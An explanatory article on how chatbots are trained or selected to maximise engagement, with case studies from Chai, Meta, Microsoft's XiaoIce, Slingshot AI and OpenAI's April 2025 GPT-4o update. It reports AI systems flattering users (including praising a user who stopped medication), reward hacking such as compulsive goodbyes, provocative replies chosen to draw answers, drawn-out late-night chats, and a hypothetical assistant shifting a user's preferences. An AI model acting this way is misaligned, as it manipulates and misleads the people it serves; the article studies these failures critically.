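# Conversational AI Optimised for Engagement or Persuasion

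## How a conversational system comes to be rewarded for its effect on people

A conversational AI system, or chatbot, is a program that replies to people in ordinary language. Some chatbots answer questions or do tasks such as booking a table, others play a character or keep someone company, and the biggest products do all of these. Developers can judge a reply by its own qualities, such as whether it is correct, safe and useful, or by how the person reading it reacted, such as whether they wrote back, pressed a heart button, changed their mind or bought something. A company that relies on those reactions is optimising for engagement (how often, how long or how much people use the system, as recorded by its operator) or for persuasion (any influence aimed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour, including by giving good reasons). Companies often combine both ways of judging replies, and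 the proportions matter because the same underlying model can become quite different products depending on which reactions count.

### From predicting text to raising a score

Modern chatbots run on a language model, a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). In the first phase of training, called pretraining, developers feed the network a huge quantity of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but bad at answering people. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B responding to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model gives George W. Bush's name, then continues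 with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organisations and calendar facts about 2009. A model with further training answers the same prompt in two sentences.

That further training is called post-training, and the classic recipe for it comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) noted that predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions. They hired 40 contractors to write example answers for the network to imitate. The contractors then compared several of the network's own outputs for the same prompt and marked which they preferred. The researchers used those preferences to train the network to produce the kind of output the contractors had chosen. Developers have since added other stages, such as training on mathematics and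 programming problems, where a program can often check and score the answer. No program can check a conversation about someone's marriage in that way, so the score for open-ended conversation still has to come, directly or indirectly, from how people react.

The score is the *reward*, the number that training or selection is meant to maximise. Lambert explains it with a thermostat that gets 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target temperature and 0 otherwise. A thermometer supplies the reading constantly, but for a chatbot the reading arrives only after someone has seen the reply, which is too slow for training on millions of replies.

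Developers therefore build a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict the reward for any candidate reply. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, writing for the chat-app company Chai Research, define theirs as a probability:

$$R(x,y) = P(\text{the reply is engaging} \mid x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far and $y$ is the candidate reply. They train such a model on labelled past replies. In the simplest version of their scheme, a past reply counts as engaging if the user sent any message after it. The app's logs already contain this label, so no one has to read the conversation to produce it.

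*Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and score: the system acts, receives a reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more frequent. For a chatbot the action is normally a whole reply. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the loop for ChatGPT. The model gets a prompt and writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. In symbols, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises the average reward of the replies it produces:

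$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,R(x,y)\,]$$

Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model is only a stand-in for what people want. Lambert warns that if training optimises for its score hard enough, the score keeps rising while the quality people wanted peaks and then falls. This is a case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what it was meant to represent.

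There is a cheaper way to use a reward model, and it leaves the language model alone. In *best-of-n selection* the system generates $n$ candidate replies and sends the one with the highest score:

$$y^{*} = \arg\max_{y \in \{y_1, \dots, y_n\}} R(x,y)$$

Best-of-n can make a rare kind of reply common without any retraining, even though it can only pick from what the model already produces. If the model writes a certain kind of reply one time in twenty, that kind will appear among four independent candidates about 19% of the time, and among sixteen about 56%. If the reward model scores that kind highest, users will see it at those rates instead of 5% of the time.

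The last tool is the *A/B test*, a trial in which an operator randomly gives users one of two versions and compares their behaviour. Irvine and colleagues randomly assign some users to a plain chatbot and others to the same chatbot plus a reward model, then track both groups. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a release and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down, preferences between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use. A company that repeatedly uses these tests to choose the version that keeps people talking longer is selecting for long conversations, even if it never rewarded them in training.

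### Length, feeling and decision

The cases that follow mostly involve three effects on people: prolonging the conversation, evoking a feeling, and influencing a decision. An operator cannot use any of these directly as a reward, so it has to choose a recorded quantity as a proxy.

Conversation length looks like the easiest measure to use. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (Gao, Galley and Li, 2018), a survey from before the current generation of chatbots, defines conversation-turns per session as the average number of exchanges between bot and user in one sitting. It lists this number as something to minimise for systems that answer questions or complete tasks, but as the measure of success for systems built for chitchat. Twenty turns is a failure when booking a flight but a success for a companion chatbot, which is built around a lasting character and a continuing relationship with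 the user. People use a general-purpose assistant for both tasks and chat, often in the same conversation.

Irvine and colleagues use a closely related measure, mean conversation length, which is the average number of messages a user sends per session. A company's ultimate goal is more often retention, the share of new users who are still active after a set number of days. Chai usually measures retention at thirty days, which requires keeping the same group of users on the same chatbot for the whole month, so quicker signals are appealing. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) at Meta record whether a user continues the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. They say they need reward models to predict engagement statistics reply by reply because the training procedure cannot optimise those statistics directly.

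Another message from the user is taken as a sign of a long conversation, a long conversation as a sign that the user will return next month, and returning as a sign that they enjoyed it. Each inference is plausible, and Irvine and colleagues say openly that they assume captivated users talk longer and return more. But people also keep writing because they are confused or upset, or because the chatbot still hasn't answered their question, and their messages count the same as those from people who are enjoying the conversation.

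Companies usually record users' feelings through a button. Nie and colleagues treat a "love" emoji as a sign that a reply resonated emotionally, and a thumbs-up as a sign that it was helpful or accurate. Both are user signals, traces of user behaviour that a company uses as feedback. They record only how people felt when they read the reply, and only for those who pressed a button.

A decision leaves the clearest record because it is often logged directly. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) counts the share of people who select a sponsored book and compares it with the 20% expected if people picked randomly among five books. To measure a change in opinion, researchers typically ask the same survey question before and after the conversation and take the difference. Decisions also differ from the other two targets because someone other than the user sets the desired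 outcome. A reward for length is the same whether the conversation is about football or grief, but a reward for a sale favours one product, and the person who profits from it may not be part of the conversation.

### One message at 1 a.m.

In this invented example, the reply a chatbot sends depends on which record its reward model was trained on. A user has spent an hour telling the chatbot about a quarrel with their sister. At 1 a.m. they write that they have work in the morning and should go to bed. The system generates three candidate replies and scores them with the reward model before sending one. The operator could have trained that model on any of three records: whether the user writes again within ten minutes, presses the "love" emoji, or buys something before closing the app. The scores are made-up probabilities of each event.

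| Candidate reply | Length: writes again | Excitement: presses "love" | Sale: buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Of course. Just one thing before you go: what did she say after you hung up?" | **0.71** | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| "What you did tonight took real courage. I don't know anyone else like you!" | 0.48 | **0.34** | 0.02 |
| "Sleep well. If your mind is racing, the bedtime stories pack is half price until two." | 0.22 | 0.05 | **0.06** |

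The user gets the question about the sister when the reward is for length, the compliment when it is for excitement, and the offer when it is for a sale. The language model and the drafts are the same in all three cases, and only the column that the operator reads is different.

Real systems tend to combine several rewards. OpenAI says of its own training that the set of reward signals and their relative weighting shape the model's behaviour. If the operator here adds the length and sale columns together, it has to decide how many further messages one sale is worth. The question about the sister gets the highest total if a sale is worth fewer than about ten messages, and the bedtime stories do if it is worth more. Someone who will never see this conversation can therefore change which reply the user reads by adjusting that number in a spreadsheet.

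The table omits a fourth candidate, a plain "Good night, talk tomorrow." An accurate reward model for length would give it a very low score, perhaps 0.05, because sleeping people do not write back within ten minutes. A reward for retention could favour it, since someone who slept well may be more likely to return the next evening. Gao and colleagues describe a similar choice at Microsoft, whose social chatbot XiaoIce included many practical skills that shortened individual sessions, on the theory that a useful companion leads to more conversation in the long run. Retention is a gentler target than a reply within ten minutes, but the user's sleep still counts only for its effect on usage.

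With best-of-n selection, an operator can restore the old behaviour the same day by swapping the reward model. Reinforcement learning on the same scores would change the model itself. With each update, it would write more replies like the winning one and fewer like the others, until the plain good night rarely appeared among the candidates.

### What a conversation adds to a ranked feed

Optimising for engagement predates chatbots. Social media companies have for years ranked posts and videos by expected clicks, and much of the worry about engagement comes from that practice. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) compares the two settings step by step. A feed mostly orders items that already exist, and its operator learns about a person from which items they pick. A user tells an assistant in their own words what they are worried about, what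 they want and what they believe has happened, and the assistant can ask questions to find out more. It can also write something new for that person. If the product has a memory, what it learns in one conversation can shape what it writes days later.

The difference is clearest when the person resists, because each refusal gives a chatbot material for a better argument. Scrolling past an advertisement in a feed reveals little, since the person might dislike the product, already own it or be in a hurry. Someone who tells a chatbot "I can't afford it" has named the obstacle, and the chatbot can offer instalments in its next message. If they then say that they don't trust instalments, it can respond to that concern.

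Li and colleagues call this a tightening of the feedback loop. They present it as a hypothesis about what the design makes possible, and have not measured whether chatbots influence people more than feeds do. They also point out that the same abilities can make an assistant more helpful. A doctor or a friend also listens to objections and answers them, and an assistant that knows why its last suggestion was unwelcome can make a better one. Whether this knowledge serves the user depends on what the system is optimised for.

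### Why any influence that works will pay

A chatbot rewarded for human reactions is like a thermostat that can hold a match under its own thermometer. An ordinary thermostat can raise the reading only by warming the room, but one with a match could be rewarded while the house stayed cold. The chatbot's only actions are words, and they go directly to the person whose response is the measurement.

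Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a system trained to maximise a reward signal has an incentive to influence the source of that signal by any available means. Many of these means are fine, such as giving a clear explanation or telling a good joke. But users may also give a thumbs-up to flattery, to replies that leave out bad news, or to sycophancy, which is researchers' term for telling people what they want to hear rather than what is accurate or good for them. Manipulation, roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, may be rewarded too. The reward distinguishes between these behaviours only to the extent that people react to them differently. Because training reinforces whatever scored well, the bad ones can arise without anyone at the company intending them or the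 model planning them. Companies also have a strong commercial incentive to train on user feedback. Williams and colleagues note that it costs them nothing, fits their interest in increasing usage, and lets them tailor replies to each person.

The problem is hardest when the user's reaction is sincere. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction. Soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than the long, difficult work of encouraging good habits, so the assistant reassures her and supports her eating fast food. This causes a preference shift, a change in what Alice herself wants. She ends up content and rates the assistant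 well from then on, and an A/B test on satisfaction would also favour its behaviour. Holding the assistant to Alice's original wishes forever would not fully solve the problem, because people also change their minds for good reasons, and the assistant would keep enforcing wishes she had good reason to abandon.

An incentive does not guarantee the behaviour it rewards. Training can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce, rewards for accuracy or safety may discourage the behaviour, and many users react badly to being flattered or pressured.

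## Chat apps trained to keep people talking: Chai and Meta

Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in May 2014 as a chatbot meant more for companionship than for tasks. In *From Eliza to XiaoIce*, Shum, He and Li (2018) measured its success by conversation-turns per session and wanted it to keep bringing up new topics. In one of their sample chats, a user asks what time it is. XiaoIce answers with a related remark before giving the time, then asks whether the user is planning a trip.

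XiaoIce did very well by this measure, averaging 23 turns per session according to *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2018). Zhou and colleagues knew that a bot could inflate the number by repeatedly answering "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which prolongs the current conversation but drives people away. They therefore averaged over millions of users and one to six months at a time, long enough for such a tactic to backfire. Their logs also contain a text conversation of 7,151 turns that lasted 29 hours and 33 minutes. They imposed a 30-minute timeout on sessions "for the sake of the user's health", although this works against maximising turns.

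In another conversation that Zhou and colleagues print, a woman exhausted from waiting for a late train begins by saying good night. XiaoIce answers that it isn't sleepy yet. It suggests bed in its next message, but the chat continues for more than thirty turns, mostly about love and her recent breakup, and she says good night several more times. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success because she seems to end in better spirits. It may have been one, but the number of turns doesn't measure whether she felt better or worse.

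Engineers at Microsoft still did much of the optimising by hand. They added a skill or changed a rule, then kept the change if the metrics improved. Five years later, Chai used a model to score every candidate reply.

### Chai: write again, and don't press retry

People use Chai's app to talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. For their 2023 experiments, Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), which is far smaller than current models. They first trained it further on novels, because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

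Chai Research reported on its engineering blog that its chatbots sent over 70 million replies a day. Users pressed a button to get a different version of about one reply in five, or 14 million a day. The company also counted 6 million conversation endings and 700,000 star ratings a day.

Irvine and colleagues turned these traces into training labels. The continuation label marks a reply as engaging if the user sent another message, and stricter versions require two or more. The retry label marks a reply as engaging unless the user asked for another version, and a third label uses the star ratings. They trained a small reward model to predict a label, and the app used the model's scores to choose among four candidate replies (best-of-n selection).

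The A/B tests against the plain chatbot usually ran for twelve hours, and conversations got longer almost every time. A reward model trained on 12 million continuation labels lengthened them by 51%. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain, while a reward model ten times larger added only 5, so an app with heavy traffic has an advantage that newcomers can't easily match. Chai stayed with four candidate replies. Using sixteen added almost 14 points more, but they took four times as much computation to generate, and in a separate test one extra second of waiting shortened conversations by 3%.

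Irvine and colleagues report an overall gain in conversation length of up to 70%, well above the roughly 50% in the comparisons they describe individually. The paper is also visibly a draft in places, with an "X%" where a result should be, so the 70% is best read as a company's headline figure.

Chai Research calls retention its "north star metric". In the most informative experiment, the researchers gave separate groups of new users either the plain chatbot or a version with one of three reward models, then measured retention over thirty days.

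| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| User writes again | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not press retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, and the retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. If ten in every hundred new users would have stayed for a month anyway, thirteen would have stayed with the best reward model.

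The reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. This is evidence against the assumption that people who talk longer are also more likely to return, which Chai had built into its testing. A reward model normally got a thirty-day trial only if it had first beaten the previous best on conversation length. The retry model would have failed that test against the continuation model, even though it retained about twice as many extra users. A plausible reason is that users press retry because they dislike a particular reply, whereas they write again for many reasons.

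The star ratings support the same conclusion. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. Using a reward model to favour four-star replies increased conversation length by only 1.2%, well within the margin of error, but using one only to avoid replies with one or two stars increased it by almost 10%. So a good part of Chai's gain probably came from sending fewer bad replies, which most people would consider an improvement in the chatbot.

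### Does offensive language keep people?

Retention figures don't show what the winning replies were like. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023), also at Chai, studied the safety of replies in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*. They put five versions of the GPT-J chatbot on the app, compared thirty-day retention, and used an automatic classifier to estimate how likely each version's replies were to be safe.

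Lu and colleagues conclude that safety and enjoyment can go together, and part of their data supports this. The starting version scored 50.5% for safety. Further training on cleaner literature raised that to 60.0%, and retention rose by 13.7%. They then trained on chatbot replies that users had rewritten in the app, leaving out the unsafe rewrites. This raised safety to 70.2%, and retention was 20.6% higher than at the start.

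But when they trained on all the rewrites, including the unsafe ones, safety dropped to 45.7%, the lowest of the five chatbots, while retention was +27.6%, higher than the safest chatbot's. Adding a filter to block unsafe responses from the chatbot trained on all the rewrites produced the best retention of all, +34.5%, with safety at 62.2%. So removing unsafe material from the training data seems to have lowered retention by about seven points, while blocking it at the moment of reply seems to have raised retention by about the same amount.

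Neither gap is strong evidence. Lu and colleagues give no margins of error, and if theirs were similar to the 4.5 points in the other Chai experiment, a seven-point difference could be partly luck. They acknowledge that the rewrites themselves may matter more than safety does, which is plausible because a rewrite shows exactly what a user wanted to read. Their definition of safety is also narrow. The tools check for things like hate, sexual content and violence, so a character that made someone feel guilty for leaving would pass.

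### Replies that provoke an answer

In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used 3.1 million messages from BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, to train classifiers that predicted how a user would respond to a reply. Separate classifiers predicted whether the user would write back, how long the message would be, and whether it would sound positive or joyful. The system then wrote 20 candidate replies and picked the one that the classifier in use scored highest.

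The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 check the chosen replies for bad behaviour, and its answers matched their own more than 90% of the time. Crowdworkers separately compared each chosen reply with one from the ordinary chatbot. The last column below gives the share of comparisons the chosen reply won minus the share it lost.

| How the system picked a reply | Controversial | Unfriendly | Off-topic | Net preference |
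|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 17.0% | 9.0% | 11.5% | – |
| Most probable text | 16.0% | 7.0% | 13.5% | +3.0 |
| User will answer | 24.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% | −1.0 |
| User will write 20 words or more | 17.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | +12.0 |
| User will write 5 words or more, positive in tone | 9.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% | +6.5 |
| User will write 5 words or more, joyful in tone | 8.5% | 6.0% | 12.0% | +9.5 |

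Selecting replies that would get any answer from the user, the same target as Chai's simplest continuation label, gave the worst results. It made controversial replies almost 50% more common. Pang and colleagues suggest that the selected replies provoke people into writing once more. Picking the most probable of the 20 candidates did not have this effect, so the increase came from the signal rather than from selecting among candidates.

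Selecting for long answers increased unfriendly replies just as much, yet the crowdworkers preferred this version by the widest margin. That makes it more troubling in one respect, because a company that relied on side-by-side ratings would have shipped it.

The signals for positive and joyful answers roughly halved the share of controversial replies. Pang and colleagues note that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid talking about injustice or someone's terrible day. Almost every signal made the chatbot ask for information more often, from 32.5% of replies to as many as 60%, as the length reward did in the invented 1 a.m. conversation. Pang and colleagues did not send the selected replies to live users, so they could not show whether selection keeps people on an app. Chai had shown that it does, but not what the replies were like.

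### How Meta trains its characters

Meta has published the fullest account of a commercial system of this kind. CharacterFlywheel, a project by Nie and colleagues, trains the model behind the AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Between January 2024 and April 2025, the team developed 15 versions of the model based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024.

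Each round starts from recent conversations. Meta filters them for privacy and safety, drops near-duplicates and limits any single character to 3% of the sample. Paid annotators then read a conversation with two possible next replies and choose the more engaging one. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite poor replies.

These choices train the main reward model, which Meta calls a preference model. It gives each reply a score $r$, and training adjusts the scores so that the difference between two of them predicts which reply an annotator will choose:

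$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Smaller user-signal models run alongside it, trained on production logs to predict further messages and reactions.

The next step is rejection sampling, which uses best-of-n selection to produce training data. The ranking of candidate replies to a logged conversation depends partly on the estimated chances that the user will send another message and that they will give a thumbs-up. If the top reply scores above a threshold, it goes into a training set, and the chat model learns to imitate it. A short round of training on pairs of better and worse replies then fixes urgent safety and style problems.

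The chat model is then trained by reinforcement learning. It gets a real conversation up to some point, writes several possible next replies, and shifts towards those with higher preference scores. The training scores only that next reply, so it never simulates how the conversation would continue. Nie and colleagues found that the choice of conversations mattered a lot. A model trained on chats with the latest version beat one trained on chats with older versions by 10.6% in engagement depth, one of Meta's two measures.

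After automatic checks and a safety review, the candidate model goes to real users in a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new model and 10% on the old one. Engagement figures in the question that annotators answer, in the signals that help to pick training replies, and in the final A/B test. But most of the reward comes from the paid annotators' guesses about what users would find engaging.

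### Breadth and depth

Meta's A/B tests report two numbers. *Engagement breadth* is about how regularly people use the product. For each user $i$ and each period $d$ in the test week (a day, say), let $Y_{i,d}$ be 1 if the user engaged and 0 if not. With $n$ users in the group and $|D|$ periods,

$$\text{breadth} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} Y_{i,d}\right)$$

*Engagement depth* is about how much they use it. Let $S_i$ be user $i$'s total engagement over the week, and let $A_i$ be 1 if that total is above zero and 0 otherwise:

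$$\text{depth} = \frac{\sum_{i} S_i}{\sum_{i} A_i}$$

Nie and colleagues do not say whether the formula uses messages or minutes, and it would fit either. The lift of a new version is the percentage by which its group exceeds the control group.

Depth leaves out everyone who did not engage at all, so it can rise even when nobody chats more. Suppose four people send 4, 6, 50 and 100 messages in a week, on one, one, five and seven days respectively. Depth is 40 messages and breadth is 50%. If a new version puts off the two light users before they write anything, and the others carry on as before, depth rises to 75 messages, an increase of 88%. Breadth falls to 43%, which is a good reason to report both.

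Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after launch did better than the one before. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Version 14 gained 8.8% in breadth and 11.2% in depth, and version 11 gained 4.5% and 18.2%. Meta compared each version with its predecessor, so the gains build on one another, though Nie and colleagues caution that model updates do not explain all of the product's growth.

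Along the way, the share of the characters' replies with a positive tone rose from roughly 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became rarer. Needless refusals in real users' chats fell from over 20% to under 5%. Characters also followed their creators' instructions more closely, with violations falling from 26.6% to 5.8% between versions 2 and 8. From version 10 on, the model could send a picture unprompted when one seemed likely to enrich the chat, and that version gained 2.1% in breadth. But the model got worse at mathematics and programming. By version 7 it scored 50.5% on a test of hard mathematics problems, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model it started from, and 66.6% on a programming test, compared with 86.0%.

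Some of these changes are good for users. An engagement reward can evidently produce them because people dislike lectures and pointless refusals, and leave when they get them.

### The version that failed

Version 12 was the exception. Before release, Meta computes a win rate, the share of test prompts on which the reward model prefers the new version's reply to the old version's. Successful versions had scored between 50% and 65%, and version 12 reached 70.7% on prompts from real users' chats. In the A/B test, breadth was flat (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

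A second win rate had given a warning by dropping to 43.7%. It was computed with a reward model trained on chats from Meta's internal testing, which scored the old version higher more often than the new one. Nie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning had pushed the chat model towards replies that one reward model overrated. This is the kind of reward hacking Lambert warns about.

Their own accuracy figures suggest that this can happen easily. A preference model trained on comparisons up to late September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in later live chats correctly only 50% to 51% of the time, which is about chance. It did better on saved conversations, at 56% to 58%. A reward model like that is imprecise and soon goes out of date, and strong optimisation against it will exploit its errors. Version 12 also used far too many emoji, but that alone can't explain the failure,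 because version 11 did the same and was one of the most successful versions.

Meta concluded from this that the win rate should stay below 65%, ideally at 60%, and that a large gap between the two win rates is a warning sign. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. The 65% limit is a rule of thumb, based on one failure and a handful of successes, but capping optimisation in this way has since become one of the proposed general remedies for reward hacking. The rule keeps the reward model's score in line with engagement. It doesn't protect users, since a version could keep people up until three in the morning and still pass if its win rate stayed at 60%.

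### Why Meta keeps user signals out of reinforcement learning

Meta used annotators instead of directly rewarding its characters for the reactions they got from millions of people. Nie and colleagues tried models of these reactions and decided that they were unsuitable for direct use in reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

The first is delayed feedback. Users rarely press thumbs-up when a character asks a clarifying question. They save it for the final answer, so the reward model learns to score long answers above questions, even when the question made the good answer possible.

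Another distortion arises because people tend to press thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when the replies are full of thanks and good wishes. The reward model then learns to score flattery highly. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy that appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI's April 2025 update.

The reward model can also score a reply highly because of the messages before it, since a user who has been happy for ten minutes is likely to react well to almost anything. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs between uses, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A reward model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the type of chat alone.

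Outside research gives some support for this caution. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied the feedback implicit in people's follow-up messages in two public collections of chatbot logs. Training on the content of that feedback improved answers to short questions written for a test, but not to longer, more complex ones.

Meta still uses user signals to help rank candidate responses in rejection sampling, where a flawed score can do less damage than in reinforcement learning.

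### A chatbot that kept saying goodbye

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how another team at Meta used a user signal in reinforcement learning for Meta AI, the company's general assistant. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a "Love" heart, but only about one reply in a thousand gets one.

The team chose the heart partly because it correlated with retention. People whose share of hearted replies on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. But hearts were so rare that ten points is a very large difference, and the analysis doesn't show that hearts caused people to stay. The reward model predicted hearts very well, with a correlation of 0.95 between its average score and the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the assistant.

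Han and colleagues then trained three assistants that differed only in the weight on hearts, which was zero in the baseline, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one. All three had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. Each handled at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
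| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The assistants became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. They also started to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get a heart, because people often give one as they leave. The reward model learned this association, and reinforcement learning then made the assistants say goodbye more often. When one user greeted the assistant partway through a conversation, it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. Another user typed gibberish several times and got a new farewell each time.

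The tradeoff looks poor in absolute terms. Out of every 100,000 replies, the aggressive version received about 28 more hearts than the baseline, but about 2,000 more of its replies included "bye". Both heart-trained versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. In one example, a user says their day is going badly. The baseline asks what is on their mind, while the version with the higher heart score offers reassurance and lists some resources without asking.

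This is nearly the opposite of what the length signals did to BlenderBot, which asked more questions and picked more fights. Nobody intended either habit. Both result from when people give each signal, because they reply when something is left open and send a heart when the conversation is wrapping up.

The 16% drop in the helpfulness score is hard to reconcile with Han and colleagues' statement that the 28% rise came with helpfulness and safety maintained. Their recommendation of the moderate version, where they saw no repetitive goodbyes, is more persuasive, as is their admission that fully preventing this kind of reward hacking is an open problem. One fix they suggest is to count the heart only for replies that already score well on helpfulness.

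### What the companies counted

Chai and Meta measured what their apps record: messages per session, retries, stars, hearts, days of use, and whether people were still using the app after a month. Chai also scored offensive language, and Meta tracked refusals, tone and instruction-following. Nie and colleagues describe their characters as serving entertainment, social connection and well-being, but the A/B tests of each version compared breadth and depth of engagement. The results do not include whether users slept less, became more or less lonely, saw their friends more or less, or were glad afterwards about the time they had spent. Seven days would be a short time to detect such effects anyway, and this limit of A/B tests matters for measuring manipulation generally.

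The experiments show that these rewards change how long people stay, but not what other effects the rewards have on them. Those effects could well be positive for many people. The retry results in particular suggest that some users stayed because the chatbot had become better at what they came for.

*SAGE* (Zhu, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) explains why Slingshot AI chose retention over health when tuning Ash, its chatbot for mental-health support. The company rewrites the language model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before every conversation, and leaves the model itself unchanged. In each cycle, AI agents analyse recent chats and propose new instructions, which clinicians review. After ruling out candidates that do worse on tests of safety or sycophancy, the company picks the version with the best next-day retention in an A/B test of about 48 hours.

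After eight cycles, next-day retention was up by an estimated 13.2%. Compounding the measured gains would have given 29.4%, but luck usually inflates the measured gain of whichever version wins a noisy test, and Zhu and colleagues corrected for this. Only two of the eight cycles produced a clear result on their own. Some of the record gains at Chai and Meta may also be inflated by luck.

Zhu and colleagues considered using the PHQ-9, a standard questionnaire on symptoms of depression. They chose retention instead because the app logs it automatically, whereas questionnaires burden users and many never finish them. They also cite evidence that Ash users who engage more improve more on the PHQ-9, and argue that users have to return before any longer-term benefit can show. This argument is reasonable, but the users who engage more may already have been getting better, and a prompt could raise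 retention without helping anyone's depression. Next-day retention also doesn't distinguish users who return because the first conversation helped from those who return because they felt worse overnight.

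## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that rewarded thumbs-up

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that it had trained using thumbs-up clicks as a reward. Meta's team kept this kind of user signal out of reinforcement learning, partly because it favours flattery. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and the new version flattered them so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI then published two explanations, and journalists later reconstructed the decision from interviews inside the company.

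### Release and rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began rolling it out on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality".

Complaints started right away. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* includes a report from a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

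OpenAI spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt to reduce the behaviour quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Fortune reported that Altman posted on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped it would reach paying users later that day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In its longer account of 2 May, OpenAI identified the new reward for thumbs-up.

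### How a second reward changes the winner

The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company called this an early assessment and did not publish the rewards or their weights.

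An invented example shows how this could happen. A user asks whether to put their savings into the cereal cafe, and the model drafts a candid reply about the risks and a flattering one about the user's vision. Training scores each draft with a weighted sum:

$$R = (1-w)\,P + w\,T$$

Here $P$ is the primary reward, $T$ is the predicted chance of a thumbs-up, and $w$ is the weight on $T$. The candid reply has $P = 0.8$ and $T = 0.4$, while the flattering reply has $P = 0.6$ and $T = 0.7$. Using memory to tailor the compliment, perhaps by mentioning the user's grandmother's diner, raises the flattering reply's $T$ to 0.9.

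| Training set-up | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward only | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Memory added, no thumbs reward | **0.80** | 0.60 |
| Thumbs reward added ($w = 0.3$), no memory | **0.68** | 0.63 |
| Both added | 0.68 | **0.69** |

The candid reply still wins if only one of the changes is made, so a company that tested them separately would see it win both tests. When both are made, the flattering reply wins, although its primary score is as low as before. For flattery to win, the weight on thumbs would have to exceed 40% without memory, but only about 29% with it.

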